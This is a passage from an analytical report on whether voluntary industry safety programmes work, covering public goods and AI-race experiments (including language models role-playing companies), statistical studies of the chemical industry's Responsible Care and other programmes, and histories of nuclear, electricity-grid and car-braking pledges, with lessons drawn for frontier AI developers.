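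Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let players set up institutions that sanction their own members. In theory, some of these would cover only part of the group. Players did form institutions, which raised cooperation and group welfare. But in the working-paper version, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006) report that players were unwilling to set up institutions that let some people free-ride. In the example, three players who refuse to go ahead without the fourth each give up 4 tokens.

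This refusal may make sense. If the three never go ahead without the fourth, the fourth will join, because joining earns 32 tokens and staying out earns 20. This in effect sets the participation threshold at four, with the usual risk that one refusal leaves everyone with 20. Companies that resent a rival for staying outside a safety programme might likewise abandon it, even though it would still benefit them. Models based on profit alone would not account for this.

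Strict terms can also keep members away. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm tested several institutions, including one that required coalition members to do whatever was best for the members as a group. With the Zurich payoffs, each token contributed by a member of a two-player coalition returns only 0.8 tokens to the pair, so this rule would require no contributions. With three members, each token returns 1.2 tokens to the group, so all three would have to give everything. A fourth player would then lose 12 tokens by joining. Few players joined the coalitions in the experiment, as theory predicts. An industry programme faces the same trade-off between stringency and coverage, because the duties that would help members most as a group also give each company a strong reason to stay out.

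### Rules that players choose for themselves

Legal penalties, unlike punishment by other players, usually come from outside the group and may be too small to deter anyone. In the Zurich game, a player gains 12 tokens by withholding 20, so a fine of 4 would not stop a selfish player. In *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent*, Tyran and Feld (2006) compared public goods games under no law, a severe law with a penalty large enough to deter free-riding, and a mild law with a penalty too small to do so. They imposed the mild law on some players and let others vote on it.

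In an earlier version of the paper, Tyran and Feld report that severe sanctions deterred free-riding almost perfectly. The mild law failed to achieve compliance when the experimenters imposed it, but players complied much more when they had chosen it themselves. Votes for the law led people to expect others to cooperate, and people tended to obey if they expected many others to obey.

The vote therefore seems to have worked partly by giving players information about one another. It may also have sorted the groups, since a group that votes for a law probably contains more cooperative people to begin with. If sorting explains much of the difference, a vote on a weak rule will not make a reluctant industry comply.

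*The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, a survey of experiments, finds that cooperation tends to be higher under chosen rules than under imposed ones. But many players never manage to adopt a rule, and they often do poorly, so the survey does not conclude that choosing is better than imposing. For example, if half of all groups adopt a rule and contribute 80% of their tokens, while the other half adopt none and contribute 20%, the average contribution is 50%. An imposed rule that gets every group to contribute 60% would do better overall, even though 60% is less than the 80% contributed by groups that chose a rule.

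The survey identifies three main barriers to adopting a rule: the cost of running it, the remaining incentives to free-ride under it, and a lack of opportunities to learn. At least the first two also apply to AI developers, who would have to pay for audits and could still gain by skimping on safety in ways an auditor misses.

### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a race between technology companies. The main analysis covers 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending.

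The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had taken risks could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe rounds, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. The table shows expected payoffs for two simple ways of playing, alongside what people did from the second round onwards.

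| Maximum risk of a setback | Each player's payoff if both are always safe | Each player's payoff if both are always unsafe | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 90%, people made more unsafe choices than safe ones, even though two reckless players do far worse than two careful ones. The rules make an unsafe choice tempting, because a single unsafe round is enough to win a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe. That round raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99 and carries only a 10% chance of a setback, even in the riskiest version.

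Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe play was somewhat more common in the 10% version, which the researchers added later.

Fernández Domingos and Han's main findings come from exploratory analysis. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one, which fits the idea that careful companies become less careful when competitors cut corners. But in the regression they had planned in advance, the link was less than half as strong as in the comparable exploratory model and narrowly missed statistical significance. The planned regression allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title,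 was significant in only one of their two fullest exploratory models.

Players could not sign a pledge or punish a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han propose testing commitments, monitoring and liability next, which would make the experiment much more like the choice between voluntary frameworks and mandates.

### Language models playing companies

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) also had seven large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, take the role of companies in the same two-player race. The share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 33%, but it chose the unsafe option in nearly every decision at the lowest risk level and in almost none at the highest.

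A model may play quite differently from people even when its average is close to theirs. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. In races with three to five players, adding players had no consistent effect. One model's unsafe share rose from 16% to 27% and then fell to 22%, while another's stayed between 84% and 87%.

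The wording of the prompt mattered more. Pham and colleagues told some models that they were playing a cautious or risk-seeking executive. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised the unsafe share by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, risk preference as measured had almost no relation to how they played.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model understood the game, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The larger models may well do better, but making a legal move doesn't by itself show that a player understands the incentives.

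This sensitivity to wording is a problem for more elaborate simulations. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), language models play AI companies, their funders and a regulator, and the companies divide their effort between research, safety and products. The prompts also give companies a character, and one describes a company that wants to show that putting safety first can be commercially viable. If that company then invests heavily in safety, the description may be the reason.

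Language models have also played the public goods game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason before they answer become free riders. Standard theory predicts this of selfish players, but most people don't free ride in the first rounds. Such simulations can help researchers find mistakes in an experiment before they run it on people, but they are poor evidence of what a company would do.

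### From students to companies

Differences between conditions in these experiments, such as the rise in contributions when players can punish, are more likely to carry over to companies than the exact rates are. The stakes were small, with students in Zurich earning an average of 41 Swiss francs (about $32 at the time) for a session of about two hours. A developer that delays a model could lose far more and may be less willing to sacrifice money for fairness.

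Students also spent their own money, while a company's board answers to shareholders for what it spends. Fehr and Gächter think that anger at free riders drives much of the punishment, but an executive would need a better reason than anger to spend company money on punishing a careless rival. Profit may be one, since a company that exposes a rival's poor testing might win that rival's customers. Punishment in the Zurich game brought no direct profit.

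The largest difference between the experiments and industry is probably information. Players in the public goods game knew exactly what a contribution was worth and saw what everyone had given before they decided whom to punish. Developers can only guess how much risk another month of testing removes, and without external audits they see little of what their rivals do. But the students also knew that the game would end after ten rounds, which gives selfish players less reason to cooperate, whereas companies expect to face the same rivals for years.

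Like the model of safety pledges, these experiments leave out harm to the public. Only players gained from the common pot, and in the AI race only a winner could suffer a setback.

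## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes in other industries

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so the effect of joining is much harder to measure than the effect of a rule in a laboratory experiment, where the experimenter decides who plays under it. But some programmes in older industries have run for decades, and since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly reports of toxic emissions from individual manufacturing plants. Economists have used these reports to test whether companies that promised to pollute less did so. Several of their studies concern Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry's trade association runs for its members.

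### Why a simple comparison misleads

Between 1988 and 2001, plants belonging to Responsible Care members had 1.59 serious accidents per 100 plants a year, while other chemical plants had 1.12, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* An accident counted as serious if it killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital. The members' rate was about 40% higher, but membership may not be the cause. Members tended to own larger plants in more polluting branches of the industry, and these may well have had more accidents with or without the programme.

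The bias can also make a programme look more effective than it is. A company that already plans to replace a polluting production line may join a programme to get public credit for the change, and the programme then appears to have caused the improvement.

Figures for members alone can't show what would have happened without the programme. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. The 2024 edition reports a 2% rise, along with a 14% increase in the number of facilities reporting such pollutants. Totals like these can change because different plants report.

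One remedy is matching. Researchers use a plant's size, sector and other recorded traits to estimate how likely its company is to be a member, then compare members' plants with non-members' plants that had a similar likelihood. This removes differences in the recorded traits but not in unrecorded ones, such as how much a company's managers care about safety.

Instrumental variables can deal with hidden differences too, but they require a stronger assumption. The researcher looks for something that affects whether a company joins but has no other effect on the plant being studied. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, give the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a New Jersey plant, joining the programme becomes cheaper for the whole company, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to be in the programme. The pressure in New Jersey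 should not otherwise affect pollution in Louisiana.

Suppose that 60% of plants with a sister plant under such pressure are in the programme, compared with 40% of other plants, and that the first group pollutes 2% less on average. If the pressure works only through membership, the 20-point difference in membership explains the whole 2%, so membership cuts pollution by about 10%. The calculation fails if Dow also copies the cleaner equipment from New Jersey to Louisiana, because pollution would then fall there even without the programme.

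### A programme without sanctions

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, cites industry polls which found that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between one chemical company and another. A careful company could therefore do little to repair its reputation alone.

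The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. Reputation was one motive, but *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) reports that the association also gave avoiding costly government regulation as a reason. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) cites Barnett and King (2008), who found that the risk of sanctions against the whole industry had risen before the programme began. Nash compared the environmental codes of US trade associations and found the same pattern elsewhere, with associations imposing codes where citizens and government think that an industry lacks self-control or is inherently unsafe.

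Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required these practices but set no targets for results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

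In the early years nobody outside the industry checked compliance. Each company assessed itself once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it never expelled anyone for this.

The programme required members to make their environmental and safety policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, tested compliance by telephoning 192 member facilities with nine questions about those policies. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded, and that only 17% of those answered all nine questions. Members began reviewing one another in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to give the information.

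### Members' pollution

King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry between 1987 and 1996, using data on 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of these firms belonged to the programme in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. The researchers weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and measured how far the result was above or below what the facility's size and sector would predict.

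Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, as expected under adverse selection. The study estimated that a firm average in every respect had about a 3% chance of belonging in 1990. The chance rose to about 5% if the firm's emissions were one standard deviation higher for its size and sector, and to about 9% if it instead operated in sectors that were one standard deviation dirtier, so the type of business mattered more than how well the firm ran it. Dirtier firms may have joined as cover for poor performance or because they had the most to learn from better-run competitors, and membership data cannot separate the two motives.

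The table shows the estimated difference in yearly improvement between members and non-members from 1990 to 1996, in standard deviations of emissions relative to similar plants. A negative number means that members improved more slowly. The ranges are based on the published standard errors.

| Comparison | Estimated difference | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Member firms with other firms | −0.045 | −0.072 to −0.018 |
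| Firms with themselves, in and out of the programme | −0.070 | −0.148 to +0.008 |
| Members' facilities with other facilities | −0.021 | −0.037 to −0.005 |
| Facilities with themselves, in and out of the programme | −0.009 | −0.050 to +0.032 |

Comparing each firm with itself over time protects better against selection bias because it removes the effect of any hidden trait that stays constant. However, the comparison relies only on firms that joined or left the programme during the study period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but are more confident that it did not speed it up.

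The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, firms outside the programme cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' cuts sped up by only about 2 points. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies that had not joined. But other changes affecting the industry around 1990 could have had the same effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

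Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a further weakness in this work. King and Lenox estimated facility size in earlier years using plants' reports of how their output had changed since the year before. Plants report this figure inconsistently, and one whose output has fallen by 20% may enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used yearly employee numbers instead, and corrected for selection with instruments such as rules on sister plants and whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

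The draft covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Before correcting for which firms chose to join, members' plants emitted roughly 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than comparable plants. After the correction, the difference shrank to between 3% and 5% and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the original gap therefore reflected which firms joined, mainly those that found it hard to cut pollution. The 95% range for the programme's effect ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so any benefit was probably small.

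The version published in 2013 used a larger sample of 3,278 plants and found more harm. Plants owned by participating firms had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants owned by other firms, and 15.1% more relative to their size. Average pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase associated with membership was equal to between three and four years of that decline. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution, but the difference between them suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the sample and the method.

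In the draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also tested the prediction of Dawson and Segerson's model that a core group of firms cuts pollution while others free-ride. They found no sign of such a core. The programme significantly reduced pollution at only about 1% of participating plants. The dirtier plants did somewhat better than the cleaner ones, perhaps because their peers put more pressure on them or had more to teach them.

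### Members' accidents

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three serious accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction. It reduced accidents that involved a breach of the programme's codes or a failure in a chemical process by 86%.

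The instrument was the share of a firm's toxic emissions that fell under strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A firm that has to cut these emissions anyway takes on little extra work by joining Responsible Care. The equipment it installs burns or absorbs exhaust gases, and should have no effect on whether a worker falls or pressure builds up in a tank.

There are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The estimate implies that without the programme, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, almost four times the rate at other plants. The sample contains only 304 accidents, and the main result is significant only at the 10% level. The estimated reduction in fatal accidents could easily be due to chance. Matching gives a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants a year, roughly 30% of the accidents members would otherwise have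 had. Even this smaller reduction would prevent about $180 million a year in property damage.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran use companies' costs to explain why a programme would prevent accidents but not pollution. Accidents raise insurance and liability costs, and a company can prevent many of them cheaply if senior managers pay attention. Responsible Care encouraged this attention by requiring chief executives to sign the yearly reports and answer to their peers at quarterly regional meetings. Cutting pollution, however, often requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals involved, so a company that emitted less of them might gain nothing.

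This explanation fits both results, though neither study tests it directly. It would also apply to AI, where a developer loses a great deal if its own systems fail or someone steals its model, but much less if a stranger misuses the model to harm others. A voluntary framework may therefore reduce the first kind of risk more than the second, unless liability or a mandate makes the developer responsible for both.

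The benefit may not have lasted either. When Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years from 1995 to 2010, they found no significant difference in accidents between members and non-members. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, report that laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. By then, much of what members had promised was also compulsory for their competitors, so comparing the two groups could reveal little about the programme's effect.

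### After outside certification became compulsory

Critics of Responsible Care had long blamed its poor results on the lack of outside checks. In 2005 the association began requiring every member to have its management system certified by independent auditors. All members had to complete their first audits, at headquarters and at individual facilities, by the end of 2007. Certificates last three years.

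The change affected only members, so researchers could compare how their record and that of other chemical companies changed after 2005. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any constant gap between the groups and any trend they share. For example, if members' emissions fell by 10% and other companies' by 8%, the estimated effect of certification would be a 2-percentage-point reduction. The method assumes that both groups' records would have followed the same trend without the change.

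Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Their 2013 draft shows that emissions were falling at both members' and non-members' plants, and that members' plants stayed dirtier throughout.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found that certification had no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. But serious accidents are so rare that the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The 2014 draft covered 445 facilities belonging to programme members, with about 0.8 accidents per 100 facilities a year. At that rate, those facilities would be expected to have about 21 accidents in the six years after certification began, plus or minus nine by chance. Preventing a third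 of them would leave 14, well within that range.

The emissions result is harder to explain in this way, since plants report emissions every year. A more likely reason is that a company could be certified for an excellent system while pursuing modest goals. According to Vidovic and colleagues, the certificate shows that a company has procedures for setting environmental goals and checking its progress, but it does not set any level of emissions.

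This is relevant to proposals to audit AI developers, because an external audit can show whether a company followed its framework but does not make a lenient framework stricter.

### The 33/50 programme and ISO 14001

In 1991, the EPA's 33/50 programme invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Unlike Responsible Care, the programme had clear numerical targets. But because the baseline was 1988, reductions that companies had made before the programme began also counted towards the goal.

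Economists still disagree about how much 33/50 achieved. Li and colleagues list four studies that credit it with reducing pollution, including one by Innes and Sam (2008). A different study found that participants in several key industries did not reduce their emissions of the target chemicals once these were weighted by their danger to health. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) are also sceptical, and in earlier work they could attribute only a very small part of the participants' reductions to the programme. Much of the disagreement concerns the general trend, because emissions were also falling at companies that had not joined.

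Companies may join a voluntary programme to prevent stricter rules or, as Innes and Sam note, to encourage rules that would cost their rivals more. In the second case, the programme could reduce pollution by leading to a mandate. A comparison of members with non-members would miss this benefit because the law would apply to both.

The evidence is somewhat better for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits. Early surveys, which reported large benefits, were unreliable because in some of them the managers judging the effects of certification had probably also decided to seek it. Vidovic and colleagues single out two later studies, including Potoski and Prakash (2005), as the most systematic. Both found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more over time than uncertified ones.

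*ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, found that among makers of transport equipment, ISO 14001 certification reduced on-site toxic releases only at the 10% of sites that released the most. It did not reduce the waste that sites sent elsewhere. Vidovic and colleagues describe another study, which found that certification was evidence that a company was trying to improve its management system but did not correlate with lower emissions.

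Responsible Care modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, and members could choose a version that combined the two. Outside audits alone therefore cannot explain why ISO 14001 seems to have done better. One difference is that companies usually seek an ISO certificate individually, sometimes because customers ask for one, and can lose business without it. The chemical association imposed its certificate on all its members at once, so holding one did not distinguish a member from its peers. The ISO studies also may not have fully corrected for selection, as companies that were about to improve may have been more likely to seek the certificate.

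### Sanctions, official scrutiny and rare disasters

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in its success. They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear operators' peer-review body, which had a powerful government regulator behind it. The chemical data fit this conclusion but cannot confirm it. The association never expelled a member for breaking the codes, before or after it introduced audits, so researchers had no period with real penalties for comparison.

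The data also give reason for caution about rewarding volunteers with less scrutiny. For example, according to Vidovic and Khanna, certified companies in Mexico's Clean Industry Program can in effect delay inspections and possible fines. That may persuade more companies to join, but if a certificate shows only that a company has a management system, the regulator is relying on weaker evidence than its own inspections would provide.

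Comparing members with outsiders may not be possible for AI. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose the chemical industry partly because many of its firms never joined its programme. They note that in other concentrated industries, almost all firms tend to adopt a programme at about the same time, which makes its effect difficult to identify. Frontier AI is such an industry, as most leading developers published their frameworks within about two years of one another. The developers without a framework differ from the rest in many other ways.

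A second difficulty is that disasters are rare. Suppose that 20 developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a serious accident. Over ten years, we would expect four accidents, or two if a safety programme halved the risk. Even if the programme did nothing, there would be a 24% chance of two or fewer. A decade of experience might therefore not show whether the programme worked, and for a disaster ten times rarer, a century would not be enough.

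Researchers therefore have to measure something more frequent than disasters, and their choice of measure can change the result. Judged by emissions alone, Responsible Care would have looked useless or harmful, even though it may have prevented accidents at the same plants. A useful measure for AI would have to be closer to the causes of a disaster, such as how often outside testers get past a model's safeguards or how often a developer releases a model before finishing the tests it promised.

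## Histories of industries that used pledges, mandates or both

In nuclear power, electricity and carmaking, as in frontier AI, almost every important firm came under the same programme or law, so researchers have few firms outside it to compare. They have to compare each industry's record before and after, which other changes in the same years can distort. The four cases below are also famous, so they can show how a pledge succeeds or fails but not how often.

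### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Little radiation escaped, but every reactor owner in the country faced public hostility and harsher regulation. The owners also had a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, they must all contribute if an accident at any reactor causes more damage than private insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who thinks highly of the industry's inspectors and poorly of the government's, calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with the industry's quick response. But at the time the law limited the contribution to $5 million per reactor for each accident, far less than a long shutdown would cost, so shared liability can explain only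 part of the response.

By the end of 1979 the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. An account published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, gives the number of members as 27. It describes the arrangement as unusual because the companies oversee the institute but also gave it the authority to press them for changes. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* lists four main INPO programmes: regular inspections of each plant and the company behind it, training and accreditation, analysis of incidents, and direct assistance.

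Joseph Rees described the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known history of INPO. A team that includes experienced staff from other operators visits a plant and compares its practices with the institute's standards. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the operators' chief executives at a yearly meeting, so they all know whose plants got the worst grades.

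A company that left INPO would risk problems with its insurance as well as its peers' disapproval. The federal commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied INPO as a model for offshore drilling, reported in 2011 that the operators' mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, membership is effectively compulsory, because federal rules require reactor owners to carry insurance.

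Even so, peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. By Rees's account, INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's directors that senior management was to blame, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. Rees called the NRC the "gorilla in the closet" because a company that ignored INPO might have to deal with a regulator that could close its plant.

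Reactors ran much more reliably in the following decades. According to the federal Energy Information Administration, US plants produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced at constant full power in 1980, and about 88% in 2000. Industry figures show that automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. No US reactor has had a comparable accident since.

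It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979 and required better operator training. Later, many plants passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets, and the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that this change and the consolidation of ownership improved operating performance by about 10%. Reliable output is also an imperfect measure of safety. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the lid of the reactor vessel, down to a steel lining about a centimetre thick. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO's inspections nor the NRC's had stopped it.

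Critics object most to INPO's secrecy. Campaigners tried for years to obtain its reports under freedom-of-information law, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold copies that INPO had given it voluntarily. INPO's defenders reply that plant staff speak frankly only if their words stay private. That may be true, but the public cannot judge whether a plant deserves its grade and has to rely on the NRC's separate inspections.

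The operators also had an advantage that AI developers lack. When they founded INPO, most were regulated monopolies that could pass the cost of safety on to their customers, and none could win another's customers by spending less on safety.

### Electricity reliability before and after the 2005 law

Power companies are even more exposed to one another's mistakes, because a failure on one company's lines can spread across the grid within minutes. After a blackout cut off about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada in 1965, the industry founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC wrote standards for areas such as spare capacity and control-room staff training, and nearly all large utilities took part through regional councils. But NERC could not fine a company that broke a standard, so the company risked little beyond complaints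 from its neighbours.

This became a bigger problem in the 1990s, when utilities began to compete in wholesale markets. Money that a company spent on reliability partly benefited its rivals. NERC itself asked Congress for enforceable standards, but the bills stalled.

On 14 August 2003, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company had not cut back. FirstEnergy did not notice in time because its alarm software had failed. The disturbance spread, and about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power. The US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout estimated that it cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. It found that FirstEnergy and the regional body that oversaw its part of the grid had broken several voluntary standards set by the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC). Trees had contributed to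 earlier blackouts, including one across the western states in 1996, so the industry already knew about the danger. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

Congress made reliability standards for the power grid mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The industry still writes the standards through the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them and can order changes. The first 83 became enforceable in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. After a 2008 blackout in Florida, Florida Power & Light agreed to a $25 million settlement.

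Compliance became much easier to observe, since auditors visited companies regularly and companies had reason to report their own violations. But thousands of cases piled up, many of them minor, and in 2012 FERC approved a faster procedure for violations that posed little risk. A count of violations can't show whether compliance improved, because nobody kept comparable records before 2007.

The effect on blackouts is also uncertain. Paul Hines, Jay Apt and Sarosh Talukdar found no decline in the frequency of large US blackouts between 1984 and 2006, which suggests that the voluntary system was not making the grid steadily safer. No blackout as large as that of 2003 has spread across the country since the law passed. But if such blackouts would happen about twice in 40 years without the law, there would still be roughly a 30% chance of none between 2003 and 2026. A smaller one cut off 2.7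 million customers in the south-west in 2011, when the standards were already enforceable. Most power cuts to customers begin on local distribution lines, which the federal standards do not cover, so the average time customers spend without power is a poor measure of the law's effect.

After a cold spell disabled many Texas power stations in 2011, federal investigators recommended better protection against freezing. NERC, which also writes the industry's enforceable standards, published only a voluntary guideline, leaving a known danger largely to each owner's discretion for ten years. In February 2021 power stations froze again, and more than 4.5 million people lost electricity. FERC and NERC found that 81% of the freeze-related failures occurred at temperatures that the owners had said their units were designed to withstand. Enforceable cold-weather standards followed in 2023. The guideline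 did not prevent the 2021 disaster, though a mandate in 2012 might not have either, since frozen gas supplies also contributed.

### Automatic emergency braking in American cars

The best case for voluntary adoption comes from automatic emergency braking in cars. The system uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent collision, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In 2019, the United States had nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles, with 1,798 deaths and 574,000 injuries, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a 2024 rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

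In September 2015, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, challenged carmakers to make the technology standard without waiting for a law. The following March, IIHS (2016) announced that 20 manufacturers with more than 99% of the US market had agreed to fit it to at least 95% of their cars and trucks weighing up to 8,500 pounds, starting with the production year that began in September 2022. They had three more years for heavier trucks of up to 10,000 pounds and two more for vehicles with manual transmissions.

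The pledge contained no penalties, but a manufacturer that fell behind risked bad publicity. Each manufacturer had to submit a commitment letter and yearly figures, which anyone could read on a government website, and the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports helped to monitor progress. A manufacturer that fell behind also risked lower safety ratings, because NHTSA planned to include the technology in its five-star ratings from the 2018 model year, and IIHS and Consumer Reports used it in theirs. The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* notes that carmakers badly want five-star ratings because many buyers look at them. A legal requirement was further off, since NHTSA did not think it could realistically impose one before 2025.

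Progress was uneven at first. NHTSA reported that only four of the 20 manufacturers had made the brakes standard on more than half of their 2017 models. The table shows the share of vehicles with the technology at eight of the companies, for production years ending in August. The figures are from IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

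| Manufacturer | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Toyota | 92% | 97% | over 95% | over 95% |
| Ford | 65% | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| Kia | 59% | 75% | 94% | 100% |
| Porsche | 38% | 55% | 70% | 96% |
| General Motors | 29% | 47% | 73% | 98% |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 10% | 14% | 96% | 96% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 0% | 75% | 99% |

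By August 2023 all 20 companies had reached the target for lighter vehicles. The manufacturers supplied these figures themselves, and some of the early ones depended more on what companies had reported than on what they had installed. Jaguar Land Rover is listed at zero in 2020 because it had not reported that its systems met the pledge's requirements, although Consumer Reports found them standard on all of its 2021 models.

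Automatic emergency braking also cuts rear-end crashes by about half, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). The study matched equipment data for 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* reports a reduction of 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for model years 2021 to 2023.

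The pledge prevented only some of these crashes, since many cars would have had the brakes anyway. IIHS expected it to prevent 20,000 injuries and 42,000 crashes by 2025, or less than 1% of the rear-end crashes in three typical years. The number is small partly because new cars replace old ones slowly, and partly because the original estimate covered only the three years by which the pledge was supposed to precede a regulation.

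Carmakers had reasons besides the pledge to adopt automatic emergency braking. It was becoming cheaper, it earned credit in safety ratings, and the European Union decided in 2019 to require it on new models from 2022. But a comparison with earlier technologies suggests that the pledge also had an effect. When NHTSA's ratings programme promoted electronic stability control and rear-view systems without a pledge, only about 70% of vehicles had them. With both a pledge and ratings, emergency braking reached about 90% of new light vehicles in 2022. The technologies differ, so the 20-point gap is only a rough indication of the pledge's effect.

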